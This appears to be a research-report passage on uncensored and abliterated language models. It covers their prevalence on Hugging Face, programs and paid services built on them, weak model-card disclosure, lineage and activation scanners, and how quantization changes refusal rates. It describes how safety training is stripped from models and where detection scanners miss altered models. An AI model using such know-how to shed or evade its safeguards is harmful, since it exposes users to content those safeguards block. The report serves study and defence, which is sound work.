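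Producers mostly alter whatever models are popular. In 10a Labs' data, the share of new uncensored repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and stayed between 43 and 51 percent after that. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for four fifths of the Chinese models. Sokhansanj found that Qwen's share of uncensored repositories nearly doubled, from 16.6 percent before March 2025 to 32.1 percent afterwards. Qwen was also gaining on Llama among ordinary users in the same period, so the change is weak evidence of how easily Qwen's safety training can be removed. The uncensored models are also typical in size of models run locally, with 41 percent of 10a Labs' entries between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

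### Why the totals differ

Journalists have also counted models by label. WYSU reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 models across three labels in July 2026.

| Source | Data up to | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, inferred from their parents, training data and descriptions |
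| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Text generators that match a keyword |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | Keyword matches and prolific accounts' models, sorted by GPT-5, with 178 data sets |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models listed as abliterated |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models tagged abliterated, uncensored or heretic |

Adding the totals would count many repositories more than once. The two latest counts are the smallest because they include only models with a particular label, so the totals do not show a trend.

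Sokhansanj's method is the easiest to repeat. A program searched repository names, tags and model cards for about 18 terms, then removed image generators, speech recognizers and other models that do not produce text. It did not check whether anyone had altered the remaining models. The terms include "uncensored" and "jailbreak" but also "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", so a role-play model with its safety training intact would count. If false positives were as common as among 10a Labs' candidates, about 6,000 of the 8,608 would remain, though the two searches used different terms. Keyword searches also miss altered models with uninformative names.

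Sokhansanj tested 20 of the models and found that they complied with harmful requests far more often than unaltered models did. The test does not confirm the total count, because the selection favoured models that already looked altered.

Lin and colleagues tried to find models whose descriptions don't reveal that they are uncensored. They began with 17,104 text-generating models, most of which they found by searching for terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" (not safe for work), and 1,309 data sets connected with them. They linked each model to the models and data sets it came from. For example, the card of ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B does not mention safeguards, but it lists a training set that contains harmful content. The researchers labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as safety-trained, mostly from the models' descriptions. They used these and some labelled data sets to train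 a neural network to judge each remaining model from its description and the models and data sets linked to it.

This method classified 98.9 percent of the labelled models correctly, compared with 74.2 percent for keyword matching and 85.4 percent for Llama-3.3-70B given the descriptions. These are the only measured accuracy figures for methods like those in the other censuses. They may be too high, because the researchers chose models with clear descriptions, and unclear ones are presumably harder to classify. GPT-5 may make fewer mistakes than the older Llama model, but 10a Labs did not measure this.

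Judging models by their relatives also causes errors. A wrong label can spread from a parent to its descendants, and an uncensored model with mostly safety-trained relatives can be missed. Descriptions can also cause the network to misclassify models. It classed Meta's safety-trained Llama-3.2-1B as uncensored, apparently because its model card includes a warning about unpredictable output. The researchers also ran 84 of the models they had classed as uncensored and reported that all 84 were uncensored. They had drawn 48 of these at random, 12 for each way of making an uncensored model, and the rest were apparently parents of those 48.

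The definition of "uncensored" is a bigger problem for comparison. Lin and colleagues call a model uncensored if it lacks adequate safeguards, whether somebody removed them or the developer never added any. Their most downloaded "uncensored" model is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral AI released without any moderation mechanism. Seven of their top ten are developers' own releases, from the Mistral-7B, GPT-Neo and GPT-J families, and these account for about 40 percent of all downloads in the data set. The finding that 25 uncensored models had more than a million downloads each therefore gives little information about models with their safety training removed.

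Counting models by label requires no judgement about individual models, but the counts depend on how makers label their work. A maker who wants to avoid attention can leave out the word "abliterated". The counts also change when accounts disappear, as Triangle104's did after 10a Labs had collected its data.

Despite these differences, Lin et al. and 10a Labs both found that most uncensored repositories hold compressed copies of other uncensored models, about three quarters in the first study and two thirds in the second. The number of separately altered models is therefore in the low thousands, even where the reported total is above 10,000.

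### Share of the hub and of downloads

Uncensored models are a small part of what Hugging Face hosts. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026, within days of the end of the period 10a Labs covered. Excluding data sets, 10a Labs' total is 12,182 repositories, or 0.46 percent of those on Hugging Face. Producers' own models make up 0.13 percent.

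These percentages are low partly because many of the hub's repositories are nearly empty or hold models other than language models. Wu and colleagues found that only half of the repositories created before September 2025, or 967,002, held at least 300 MiB of files. Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories, which have almost the same cut-off date, would be 0.9 percent of those. The share among language models alone must be higher, but none of these studies counted all the language models on the hub.

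The 11,598 models in Lin and colleagues' count amount to about 0.6 percent of the 1.88 million models on the hub in August 2025. Lin and colleagues describe them as coming from more than 700,000 models, which would be 1.7 percent, but that total dates from June 2024, a year before they finished collecting.

Download figures give a slightly better idea of demand. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the whole data set, though 837 repositories had no figures. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone had 38.4 million. Automatic downloads probably inflate the number for such a widely used model, but the comparison still suggests that only a minority of users choose uncensored models. These models' share of use would be larger than their share of repositories if their users run them more often, but nobody has measured this.

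Quantized models must have had at least 21.5 percent of the downloads in Sokhansanj's whole data set, because mradermacher's compressed copies alone had that share. Sokhansanj also concludes that people mostly download uncensored models in full precision, but bases this on a figure that is too low, the 10.1 percent of downloads that went to repositories marked as quantized. Missing labels probably explain the low figure, since the study treated any repository without a quantization label as uncompressed.

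### Programs that use uncensored models

Software that relies on uncensored models shows some of what people use them for. 10a Labs searched GitHub, the largest website for sharing program code, and found 1,643 repositories that integrate or recommend an uncensored model or use one by default. Chatbots make up 37 percent of these, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools make up 16 percent each. Another 92 are for erotic role-play or stories, and nine are dedicated malware generators.

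10a Labs classed 411 of the programs, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were built for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on the absence of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous and had no category for harmless programs, reasoning that anyone who builds such a program has deliberately chosen a model without safety constraints. But a tool that summarizes documents may use an uncensored model just because it is easy to install. Weidmann compares AI models to search engines, which people can use in many ways. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WYSU that models without guardrails can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals.

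A smaller study found a much lower share. Two security professionals working with Lin and colleagues spent seven days reading GitHub repositories that mentioned uncensored models by name. They found 229 programs that used one and judged 14, or 6 percent, to be malicious. All 14 were for erotic role-play or storytelling, and the researchers considered most of the others benign. 10a Labs had also searched for words describing what a program does, which would turn up more software advertised as having no limits. The figure of 25 percent therefore depends heavily on the search terms and on who judges the programs.

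Most of the programs have few users. The 1,643 programs had about 11,600 stars in total, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, or seven each on average. The 109 programs that use huihui-ai's models had 4,264 of these stars.

Ease of installation seems to matter more than the number of models available. The descriptions of 43 percent of the programs mention Ollama, while 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family is used in 499 programs, or 30 percent. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Dolphin's place in Ollama's registry, from which a single command installs it. The number of new programs rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The acceleration began months before Heretic appeared, so Heretic was not the original cause. The timing is weaker evidence that Ollama was responsible, because 10a Labs did not check whether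 programs using ordinary models increased at the same rate.

Lin and colleagues also found 3,826 of the uncensored models in their study, or 33 percent, on at least one of five other hubs. OpenCSG had 2,473 and ModelScope had 1,670. Many smaller hubs copy models from Hugging Face to fill their catalogues, so these copies may not reflect a particular interest in uncensored models.

### Commercial suppliers

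Some companies sell online access to uncensored models, so their customers don't need to download anything. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran on such models by mid-2025, 37 of them offering erotic role-play. Of the 98 uncensored models behind these websites, 25 had licences that did not allow commercial use. The role-play service Muah.AI, with more than 14,000 active users, listed two Dolphin models under its own names. Both were GGUF copies from the account QuantFactory, but paying customers couldn't tell that they were using a redistributor's files.

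In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a general marketplace that gives programmers access to many companies' models. By 2026 the hosting company Featherless had 781 models under its "uncensored" filter. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* passes requests for altered versions of DeepSeek and GLM models to several competing providers, and switches to another if one fails.

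Venice.ai, the most developed commercial supplier in 10a Labs' study, sells access to 144 models, including ordinary ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It paid the creator of Dolphin to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model, Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition. Volunteers, including mradermacher and bartowski, then published 73 compressed or converted copies of it on Hugging Face. On GitHub, 77 repositories use either this model or Venice's paid service. Venice also sells a GLM model altered with Heretic, a tool made by hobbyists.

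Another company, Abliteration, sells a modified version of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released weeks earlier. According to Sun Media's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), the company offers it for offensive cybersecurity work and for testing other AI systems. The model still refuses to write text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm. The company's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, is also aimed at researchers, content moderation teams and defence contractors, and sells a system that lets customers set their own rules.

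Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that US companies were commercializing dangerous capabilities without oversight. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen warned of a grey market for companies that want models without safeguards. Anyone can already download an abliterated GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face, but few people have a computer that could run it, and a paid service lets them use the model without one.

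## What labels and model cards disclose

The published counts of uncensored models rely heavily on names, tags and descriptions, as do people choosing a file to run. On Hugging Face, the account owner supplies nearly all of this information.

### Who fills in the page

A model card begins with a header of labelled fields, and the rest is free text. The hub uses the header to build the tags, links and search filters on the model's page. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, owners can fill in the header through a web form, by editing the file or with a Python library. Many programs also add fields automatically when they upload a model.

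| Item | Who supplies it | What the hub does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | Mostly the owner, who can invent new ones | Shows them and lets visitors filter by them |
| Base model | The owner or the upload software | Links to that model's page |
| Relation to the base model | The hub infers it, but the owner can overrule it | Lists the variant as an adapter, merge, quantized version or fine-tune |
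| Licence | The owner, from a menu or in a custom text | Shows it and lets visitors filter by it |
| Test results | The owner | Shows them in a panel |
| Card text | The owner, often with a script | Shows it as written |

The hub checks little of this. The web form checks that the stated task, such as text generation, is one the hub recognizes. But an owner can name the wrong base model or leave it out, and the documentation describes no step at which anyone compares the stated base model, licence or test results with the weights.

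Even prolific converters sometimes left out the base-model field. julien-c, in *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, asked bartowski on behalf of Hugging Face to add the field to a model card. bartowski liked the result and promised to include it from then on.

Hugging Face recommends that model cards cover a model's intended uses, limitations, biases, training data and test results. It also asks makers of compressed copies to document differences in performance. The closest thing to a label for a model without refusals is the optional tag "not-for-all-audiences", which puts a click-through warning in front of the card. The tag concerns who should see the model and doesn't disclose changes to its weights.

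Pages in Ollama's registry are shorter. The one for huihui_ai's *command-r7b-abliterated* lists the file's size, architecture, number of parameters, compression level, licence and chat template. In a brief readme, huihui_ai identifies the original model as Cohere's Command R7B and calls the removal of refusals "crude". The chat template still contains the heading "Safety Preamble", presumably left over from Cohere's version, so a visitor who read only the template could mistake the model for a safety-trained one.

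### A compressed copy of a merge

mradermacher's *L3.1-Gradient-i1-GGUF* had 137 downloads in a month. Its card links to the model that mradermacher compressed and to a second set of files made without an importance matrix. Most of the card is a table of 24 files between 2.1 GB and 6.7 GB, with remarks such as "for the desperate" for the smallest and "fast, recommended" for Q4_K_M. The page also offers ready-made commands for running the model in llama.cpp, Ollama and other programs. Anyone who gets such a command from a friend or a forum can run the model without ever seeing the card.

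The card text does not mention that the model is a merge. A visitor can learn this by following the link to rityak's *L3.1-Gradient*, which is tagged "Merge" and "mergekit", the name of a free merging tool. Its README is only about one kilobyte long, and a separate configuration file records the recipe.

| Information | Where a visitor can find it |
|---|---|
| Size and compression level of each file | mradermacher's card |
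| Which model mradermacher compressed | mradermacher's card, as a link |
| That this model is a merge | Tags on rityak's page |
| Which models rityak combined | Configuration file in rityak's repository |
| Whether any of those models was uncensored | Those models' own pages, if their makers disclosed it |
| Licence | Not shown in the header of rityak's page |
| Calibration text | Not on mradermacher's card |
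| Tests of whether the compressed merge refuses harmful requests | Not on mradermacher's card |

The word "Safe" appears beside the README and configuration files in rityak's file list. It refers to the hub's scan for malicious code, not to how the model answers.

Some copies disclose more, such as mradermacher's *RandomMergeNoNormWEIGHTED-7B-DARETIES-i1-GGUF*, whose header lists all three parents of the merge and an Apache 2.0 licence. Its file history includes an entry called "auto-patch README.md", so a script evidently maintains the card. For a compressed copy of BigWeave-v26-95b, mradermacher included the tag "frankenmerge" but gave the licence as "unknown". The differences probably come from the merges' own cards, since a script that copies fields can only copy what the merge's maker filled in.

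### Uninformative and misleading names

A merge can have an uncensored parent without any sign of it in the name. The card for bruhzair's *prototype-0.2* describes the model as a merge and identifies its base only by a local file path containing "huihui-ai" and "Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-abliterated". Readers who don't know these terms won't recognize that the base is uncensored.

Even an explicit label can be inaccurate. The classical form of abliteration removes a single direction from a model's weights. *Qwen3.8-27B Abliteratex* (wangzhang, 2026) explains that wangzhang made the model in the repository Qwen3.8-27B-abliterated differently, by training a small add-on over ten rounds and merging it into the model. On 20 August 2026, wangzhang replaced the repository's weights with a stronger version under the same name. Compressed copies that other people made before that date would contain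 the older weights, although their links now lead to a page about the newer ones.

The label also covers models of very different quality. Abliterlitics, a project that compares such models, selected 23 abliterated variants of one model, Google's small Gemma 4 E4B. It warns that a badly made variant can lose reasoning ability, fluency or both.

### Audits of the hub

The two largest audits cover every type of model on Hugging Face, not just variants of language models. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that over half of some 1.5 million models had no model card. Elsewhere they put the figure at over 60 percent, citing earlier work. Fewer than 30 percent named a parent model, fewer than 15 percent reported accuracy, and 8 percent gave licence details.

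Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models and found cards for 1,247,149 of them (67 percent). Horwitz and colleagues reported cards for fewer than half of 1.5 million models. The hub's growth cannot explain the difference, because even if all 360,000 additional models had cards, the total would be less than 1.11 million. The two teams probably counted differently, or Horwitz and colleagues used older figures.

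The share without a card is probably much lower for variants. Laufer and colleagues found that models with a recorded parent or child almost always had a card, even if it was only a few characters long. This is partly inevitable, because variants name their parent in the base-model field of the card's header. Variants with no recorded origin are therefore missing from the family trees, and they are the most likely to be poorly documented.

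Laufer and colleagues found that a variant's card also tends to be roughly half as long as its parent's, a drop of about 5,000 characters. About 30 percent of derivatives had cards containing "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appeared on the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not on those of merges or compressed copies. Scripts also write many of the cards for merges and compressed copies, as mradermacher's pages show, so the 30 percent figure underestimates how common automatic cards are.

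The stated licence also differed between parent and child models in 15 percent of 320,065 pairs, or about 48,000. The researchers arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the direction of these changes, and 84 percent of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. Restrictive licences, including those for Gemma and several versions of Llama, mostly came early in the order, and permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 came later.

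For example, the Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, and it prohibits some uses, including sexual chatbots. Direct derivatives of Gemma models that changed licence most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such terms. A visitor who sees "MIT" on a variant's page cannot tell from that label that the original licence had restrictions, whether or not they are legally enforceable. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action. But some owners may have accepted a default or picked a familiar licence, and the data do not distinguish these cases from deliberate changes.

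Disclosure is incomplete even among models advertised as unrestricted. In the 10a Labs census, 21 percent of producers' uncensored models had no indication of the method used. For 6.3 percent of all entries, 10a Labs could not determine the original model, mostly because a redistributor had compressed a model with an invented name and left out its parent. These figures probably overstate disclosure, since 10a Labs found most of the models by searching for revealing words.

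### Reports of safety tests

No audit appears to have counted how many variants' pages report safety tests. The share is probably small, since fewer than 15 percent of models on the hub reported accuracy, which is measured more often.

Some makers of uncensored models publish refusal figures because a low number attracts users. The card for *Qwen3.8 27B absolute heresy*, a model made with Heretic, lists 2 refusals in 101 test requests, compared with 101 before the alteration. It also includes a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved from the original's. A plain compressed copy usually has no comparable figure, so its users have to assume that it refuses what the original refuses.

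### Filling gaps from related models

Horwitz and colleagues propose a map of all public models, which they call an atlas. Each model is a point, and arrows run from parent models to the models made from them. The first version has about 63,000 models. Where a model's page lacks information, they estimate it from the model's neighbours. Guessing the most common licence among models with the same parent was right 85 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for guessing the most common licence overall. They also estimated scores on a truthfulness test from the five nearest models, which reduced the average error from 8.5 points to 3.1.

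Judging a model's safety from related models would be risky, because an abliterated model and a plain compressed copy can have the same parent. Horwitz and colleagues nevertheless see little alternative to inferring the information that model cards omit. They expect any requirement to document models to fail, noting that programmers rarely document their code even though everyone encourages it. A requirement would also do nothing for the models already on the hub.

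### Recovering parentage from weights

Comparing the weights of two models can show that they are related, but not which came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a third model from the same family, called the witness.

The method treats each model as a point in a space with one dimension for every weight. Fine-tuning moves a model to a new point. Fine-tuning the same parent for different purposes usually moves it in unrelated directions, so the lines from the parent to two of its children are almost at right angles. At either child, the lines to the parent and to the other child form a smaller angle.

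If both children are equally far from the parent and the angle at the parent is 90 degrees, the angle at each child is 45 degrees. The cosine is then 0 at the parent and 0.71 at each child. In the researchers' language models, the cosine averaged 0.02 at parents and 0.55 at children. Given two models, the method picks the one with the lower cosine as the parent.

More generally, let ρ be the cosine at the parent, and let λ be the child's distance from the parent divided by the witness's distance. The cosine at the child is then

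(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ).

This is greater than ρ only if ρ is less than λ/2, so the method fails when the child and the witness have changed in very similar ways, or when the child has changed much less than the witness. Three of the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B in the test were almost identical, with cosines of about 1 at the parent, and the method got every comparison among them wrong.

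Li and colleagues tested 176 language models from 16 families. With one witness, the method identified the parent correctly in 95.3 percent of 1,542 comparisons. Averaging over every available witness raised this to 99.4 percent. A variation that compares only the main directions of change identified the original model in all 16 families. The reference answers came from Hugging Face's lineage fields and descriptions, so the test measures agreement with owners' declarations, even false ones.

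The method also worked after 8-bit compression. Li and colleagues rounded the weights of every model in three families and, using every witness, identified all three originals and the direction of all 37 parent-child links. With one witness, accuracy was 97 percent. Their rounding used a single scale for each table of weights, which is cruder than Q8_0's separate scale for each block of 32 weights. They did not test 4-bit compression, which is the most common kind on home computers.

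To test merges, Li and colleagues combined pairs of models descended from the same original, using two common merging techniques. Their method recognized the merge as a descendant of the original in 96 to 97 percent of cases with one witness, and in at least 97.5 percent with all witnesses. It does not identify the two merged models, so it could confirm that a merge comes from Llama without revealing that one of its parents was abliterated. The researchers make no claim about merges across families.

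Before using the method, someone must also establish that the models belong to the same family. For this step, the researchers tried an existing test that compares models' answers. It identified 146 of 160 true relationships and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

### Scanning for altered safety training

Users cannot tell from a model's parentage whether it still refuses harmful requests. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents a scanner that looks for signs of safety training in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The scanner gives the model pairs of similar requests, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse, and measures the distance between the activations for the harmful requests and those for the harmless ones.

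The scanner uses 16 pairs for each of three topics: harmful content, attempts to override instructions, and requests that a model should refuse. It measures the gap between the two groups in standard deviations. A gap above 3.5 passes, one between 2 and 3.5 triggers a warning, and one below 2 suggests missing safety training. A second check compares the direction of the gap with its direction in a trusted copy of the same model.

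Messenger tested 14 models: seven instruction-tuned originals, two base models without instruction tuning, two abliterated models and three uncensored fine-tunes. Each model was also given 20 harmful requests, and those with a larger gap tended to comply less often. The correlation was only −0.546, so the gap accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in compliance. Messenger also classified each model using thresholds set on the other 13, and the scanner's classification matched the model's category in 10 of 14 cases.

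| Model | Gap | Compliance rate (%) | Result of the first check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.67 | 57 | Pass |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, abliterated | 3.33 | 93 | Warning |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 4.66 | 5 | Pass |
| Gemma-2-9b-it, abliterated | 4.54 | 100 | Pass |
| DarkIdol, an uncensored fine-tune of Llama | 5.45 | 97 | Pass |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.39 | 95 | Missing safety training |

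Messenger attributes two of the four disagreements to the categories rather than the scanner. Mistral's own model counted as instruction-tuned but complied with nearly everything, and the abliterated Llama model deserved a more severe rating than a warning. The scanner was wrong about the other two, passing DarkIdol and the abliterated Gemma model although they refused almost nothing. The compliance figures are rough, since Messenger detected refusals by searching the beginning of each answer for typical phrases. The gap measurements are also uncertain, since the margin of error included the passing threshold for 62 percent of them.

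The two abliterated models had the same label but were altered differently. mlabonne made the Llama version with the standard method, which changes the weights so that the model can no longer express the direction associated with refusal. IlyaGusev found that this method worked less well on Gemma because of how its layers are built, and used a different procedure that also rescaled the layer where text enters the model. In Llama, abliteration shrank the gap and turned its direction sharply, with an average similarity of 0.45 to the original direction. In Gemma, the gap hardly changed and the similarity averaged 0.84. The label did not show that the methods differed, but both makers described them on their model cards, where a careful reader could have learned of the difference.

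Messenger reports that the second check detects the Gemma model, but the figures make this doubtful. To pass, a model needs a similarity above 0.8 and a gap within 20 percent of the trusted copy's. At the layer where Gemma's gap is normally measured, the similarity was 0.83 and the gap had shrunk by about 15 percent, so the model should have passed there. It clearly failed only at some other layers, where the similarity fell as low as 0.70. Neither check detects DarkIdol, and Messenger recommends also testing a model's answers.

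### Use on GGUF files

Neither method has a published test on ordinary GGUF files. The parentage test needs all the models in the same uncompressed layout. Li and colleagues met this condition by expanding their 8-bit numbers back into full-precision ones. Someone could expand a GGUF file in the same way, but it is unknown whether the result would be accurate enough at 4 bits.

Messenger's scanner loads models through Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, and needs a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory for an uncompressed model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In a small check with 4-bit compression, the gap for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell only from 5.67 to 5.42, and an uncensored Dolphin model still failed. This suggests that the scanner can work on compressed models, but the check covered only two models and did not use GGUF. For now, someone with a GGUF file would have to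 expand it first or scan the uncompressed model named on its page. The second option relies on the base-model field being correct.

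## Controlled tests of plain compressed copies

Researchers test whether a plain compressed copy still refuses what its original refuses by sending both the same harmful requests and comparing the answers. Nobody has retrained the copy, so if the software, prompts and settings are also the same, any consistent difference comes from the rounding.

A badly compressed model may produce gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Careful studies therefore sort answers into safe, unsafe and unusable. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) compressed Google's Gemma-7B with SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method that does not suit that model. The copy produced almost entirely irrelevant or nonsensical text. On a test with a category for such text, none of its answers counted as safe. On two tests without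 that category, automatic classifiers counted every answer as harmful, as if the model had lost all its safety training.

### Human ratings

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) used human raters in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*. They first built OpenSafetyMini, a set of 1,067 English questions that models often decline to answer. They took questions from an older collection and asked GPT-4o ten times how likely a model would be to decline each one on ethical grounds. They dropped questions that averaged below 50 percent, then removed poorly written ones by hand.

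Five linguists rated answers from four versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was a 4-bit copy made with QUIK, which leaves some of the most influential weights unrounded. Another was a 2-bit copy made with QUIP#, which stores weights in groups instead of one at a time. An abliterated version served as an example of an unsafe model.

| Version | Safe (%) | Unsafe (%) | Ambiguous (%) | Gibberish or repetition (%) |
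|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 90.6 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 90.8 | 7.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 78.8 | 13.5 | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| Abliterated, 16-bit | 58.7 | 37.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

Kharinaev and colleagues reported that safety fell by less than 0.5 percent in the 4-bit copy. Unsafe answers rose by 0.4 percentage points, or about four answers in 1,067, but safe answers also rose slightly because fewer answers were ambiguous or garbled. The difference is negligible because the raters disagreed with each other on far more answers than the few that became unsafe.

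The 2-bit copy's share of safe answers fell by 11.8 points. About half of the drop came from additional unsafe answers and nearly all the rest from gibberish. Even this copy gave far fewer unsafe answers than the abliterated model.

The human ratings covered only one 4-bit method, which was the best one for Llama. Kharinaev and colleagues also used a language model, Gemma 2 27B, to judge answers from copies made with four methods from two original models. Its verdicts matched the human ratings 92 percent of the time. The table gives the share of OpenSafetyMini answers that Gemma judged safe.

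| Version | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (%) | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. For Llama, a 2-bit copy made with AQLM was safer than a 4-bit copy made with QUIP#. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to safety except when comparing copies of the same model made with the same method.

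### Multiple-choice tests

Kharinaev and colleagues also ran SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the safest or most accurate answer. The original Llama-3.1-8B and the abliterated version both averaged 73.9 percent, although human raters had found five times as many unsafe answers from the abliterated version.

SafetyBench measures whether a model knows what is safe. The researchers counted whichever option the model rated most probable as its answer, so the model could not refuse. Abliteration suppresses refusals but leaves most of the model's knowledge in place, and a model can recognize that an act is illegal and still explain how to do it. Although the averages were equal, scores on individual topics differed widely. The abliterated model scored 70.5 percent on illegal activities, compared with 46.4 percent for the original, and did worse than the original on ethics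 and on mental and physical health.

SafetyBench can also make a model look less safe than it is. When Al Hakim and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B with the 4-bit method GPTQ, the model's SafetyBench score fell from 76.5 to 34.7 percent, but its share of safe answers to harmful requests in English fell only from 83.3 to 78.7 percent. Someone relying on SafetyBench would have passed the abliterated model and rejected the GPTQ copy.

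### Results in three languages

Al Hakim and colleagues compressed three models with five methods and tested them on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and invalid, and the researchers averaged three runs. The table gives the share of safe answers in English.

| Version | Gemma-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
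|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 92.9 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| FP8, 8-bit | 92.4 | 82.3 | 86.7 |
| LLM.int8(), 8-bit | 93.1 | 83.1 | 88.1 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 0.0 | 82.2 | 88.4 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 93.4 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 93.7 | 80.6 | 87.7 |

Apart from the broken SmoothQuant copy, Gemma and Qwen hardly changed. Llama lost 2.6 points under AWQ and 4.6 under GPTQ.

The losses were larger in languages other than English. Under GPTQ, Qwen's share of safe answers fell from 81.3 to 74.5 percent in Korean and from 81.4 to 72.3 percent in Arabic, while its English share changed by 0.1 points. Llama gave safe answers to only 15.2 percent of the Korean requests before compression, and GPTQ cut this to 6.9 percent. Some of these losses may come from invalid answers, because a model that writes worse Korean can give fewer safe answers without giving more harmful ones.

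The researchers also tried to prevent the damage by estimating which weights matter most for safety and fairness, keeping those at 16 bits and compressing the rest with AWQ. Llama's share of safe answers rose to 90.3 percent in English and 66.1 percent in Korean, well above the uncompressed original. But their main version left 60 percent of the weights uncompressed, for an average of about 11.2 bits per weight. That is more than twice the average for Q4_K_M, so the method would be of little use on a small laptop.

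### Tests of GGUF levels

Neither study tested GGUF, the format most people use at home. AWQ and GPTQ round weights differently from llama.cpp, so results for them may not apply to a GGUF file such as Q4_K_M.

Few studies have measured refusals at different GGUF levels. The broadest, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), tested six models with up to about 7 billion parameters and used a language model to judge whether each answer was a refusal. The table shows the largest change in any model's refusal rate, up or down, at each level.

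| Format | Models | Largest change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 |

No model's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points at compression levels down to Q4_K_M. But Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies after further safety checks, and recommends treating Q5_K_M as the lowest level that looks consistently stable.

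The very large changes under AWQ and GPTQ are harder to interpret because Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ copies in other software, which may have formatted the conversations differently. The measured refusal rate also depends heavily on how refusals are counted. For Mistral-7B at Q4_K_M, a search for typical refusal phrases and the judge gave rates 65 percentage points apart.

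Ordinary quality tests did not reveal the worst cases. A GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B scored 8 points higher than the original on a measure of text quality, but its refusal rate, measured by matching phrases, fell by 68 points. The tests people usually use to choose a compression level, such as Kurt's, could miss such a failure.

Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026) has similar results for GGUF, but it appears to come from the same project, so it is not independent confirmation. At Q4_K_M, all four models kept at least 93 percent of their safety score, which also covers bias and truthfulness. At Q2_K, Llama-3.2-1B lost 35 points and the larger Llama-3.2-3B gained 6.

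### Why copies of the same model differ

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested fewer models but controlled more carefully for chance. Kaya first measured how much answers change when compression is too mild to matter. The 8-bit copies of three small models gave different text from the originals for most prompts, and a judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10 percent of them. These changes went in both directions, so the overall rates stayed about the same.

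A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) concludes that compression systematically weakens safeguards, and illustrates this with a request that a 16-bit model refused and a 4-bit copy answered, but on its own that example could be due to chance.

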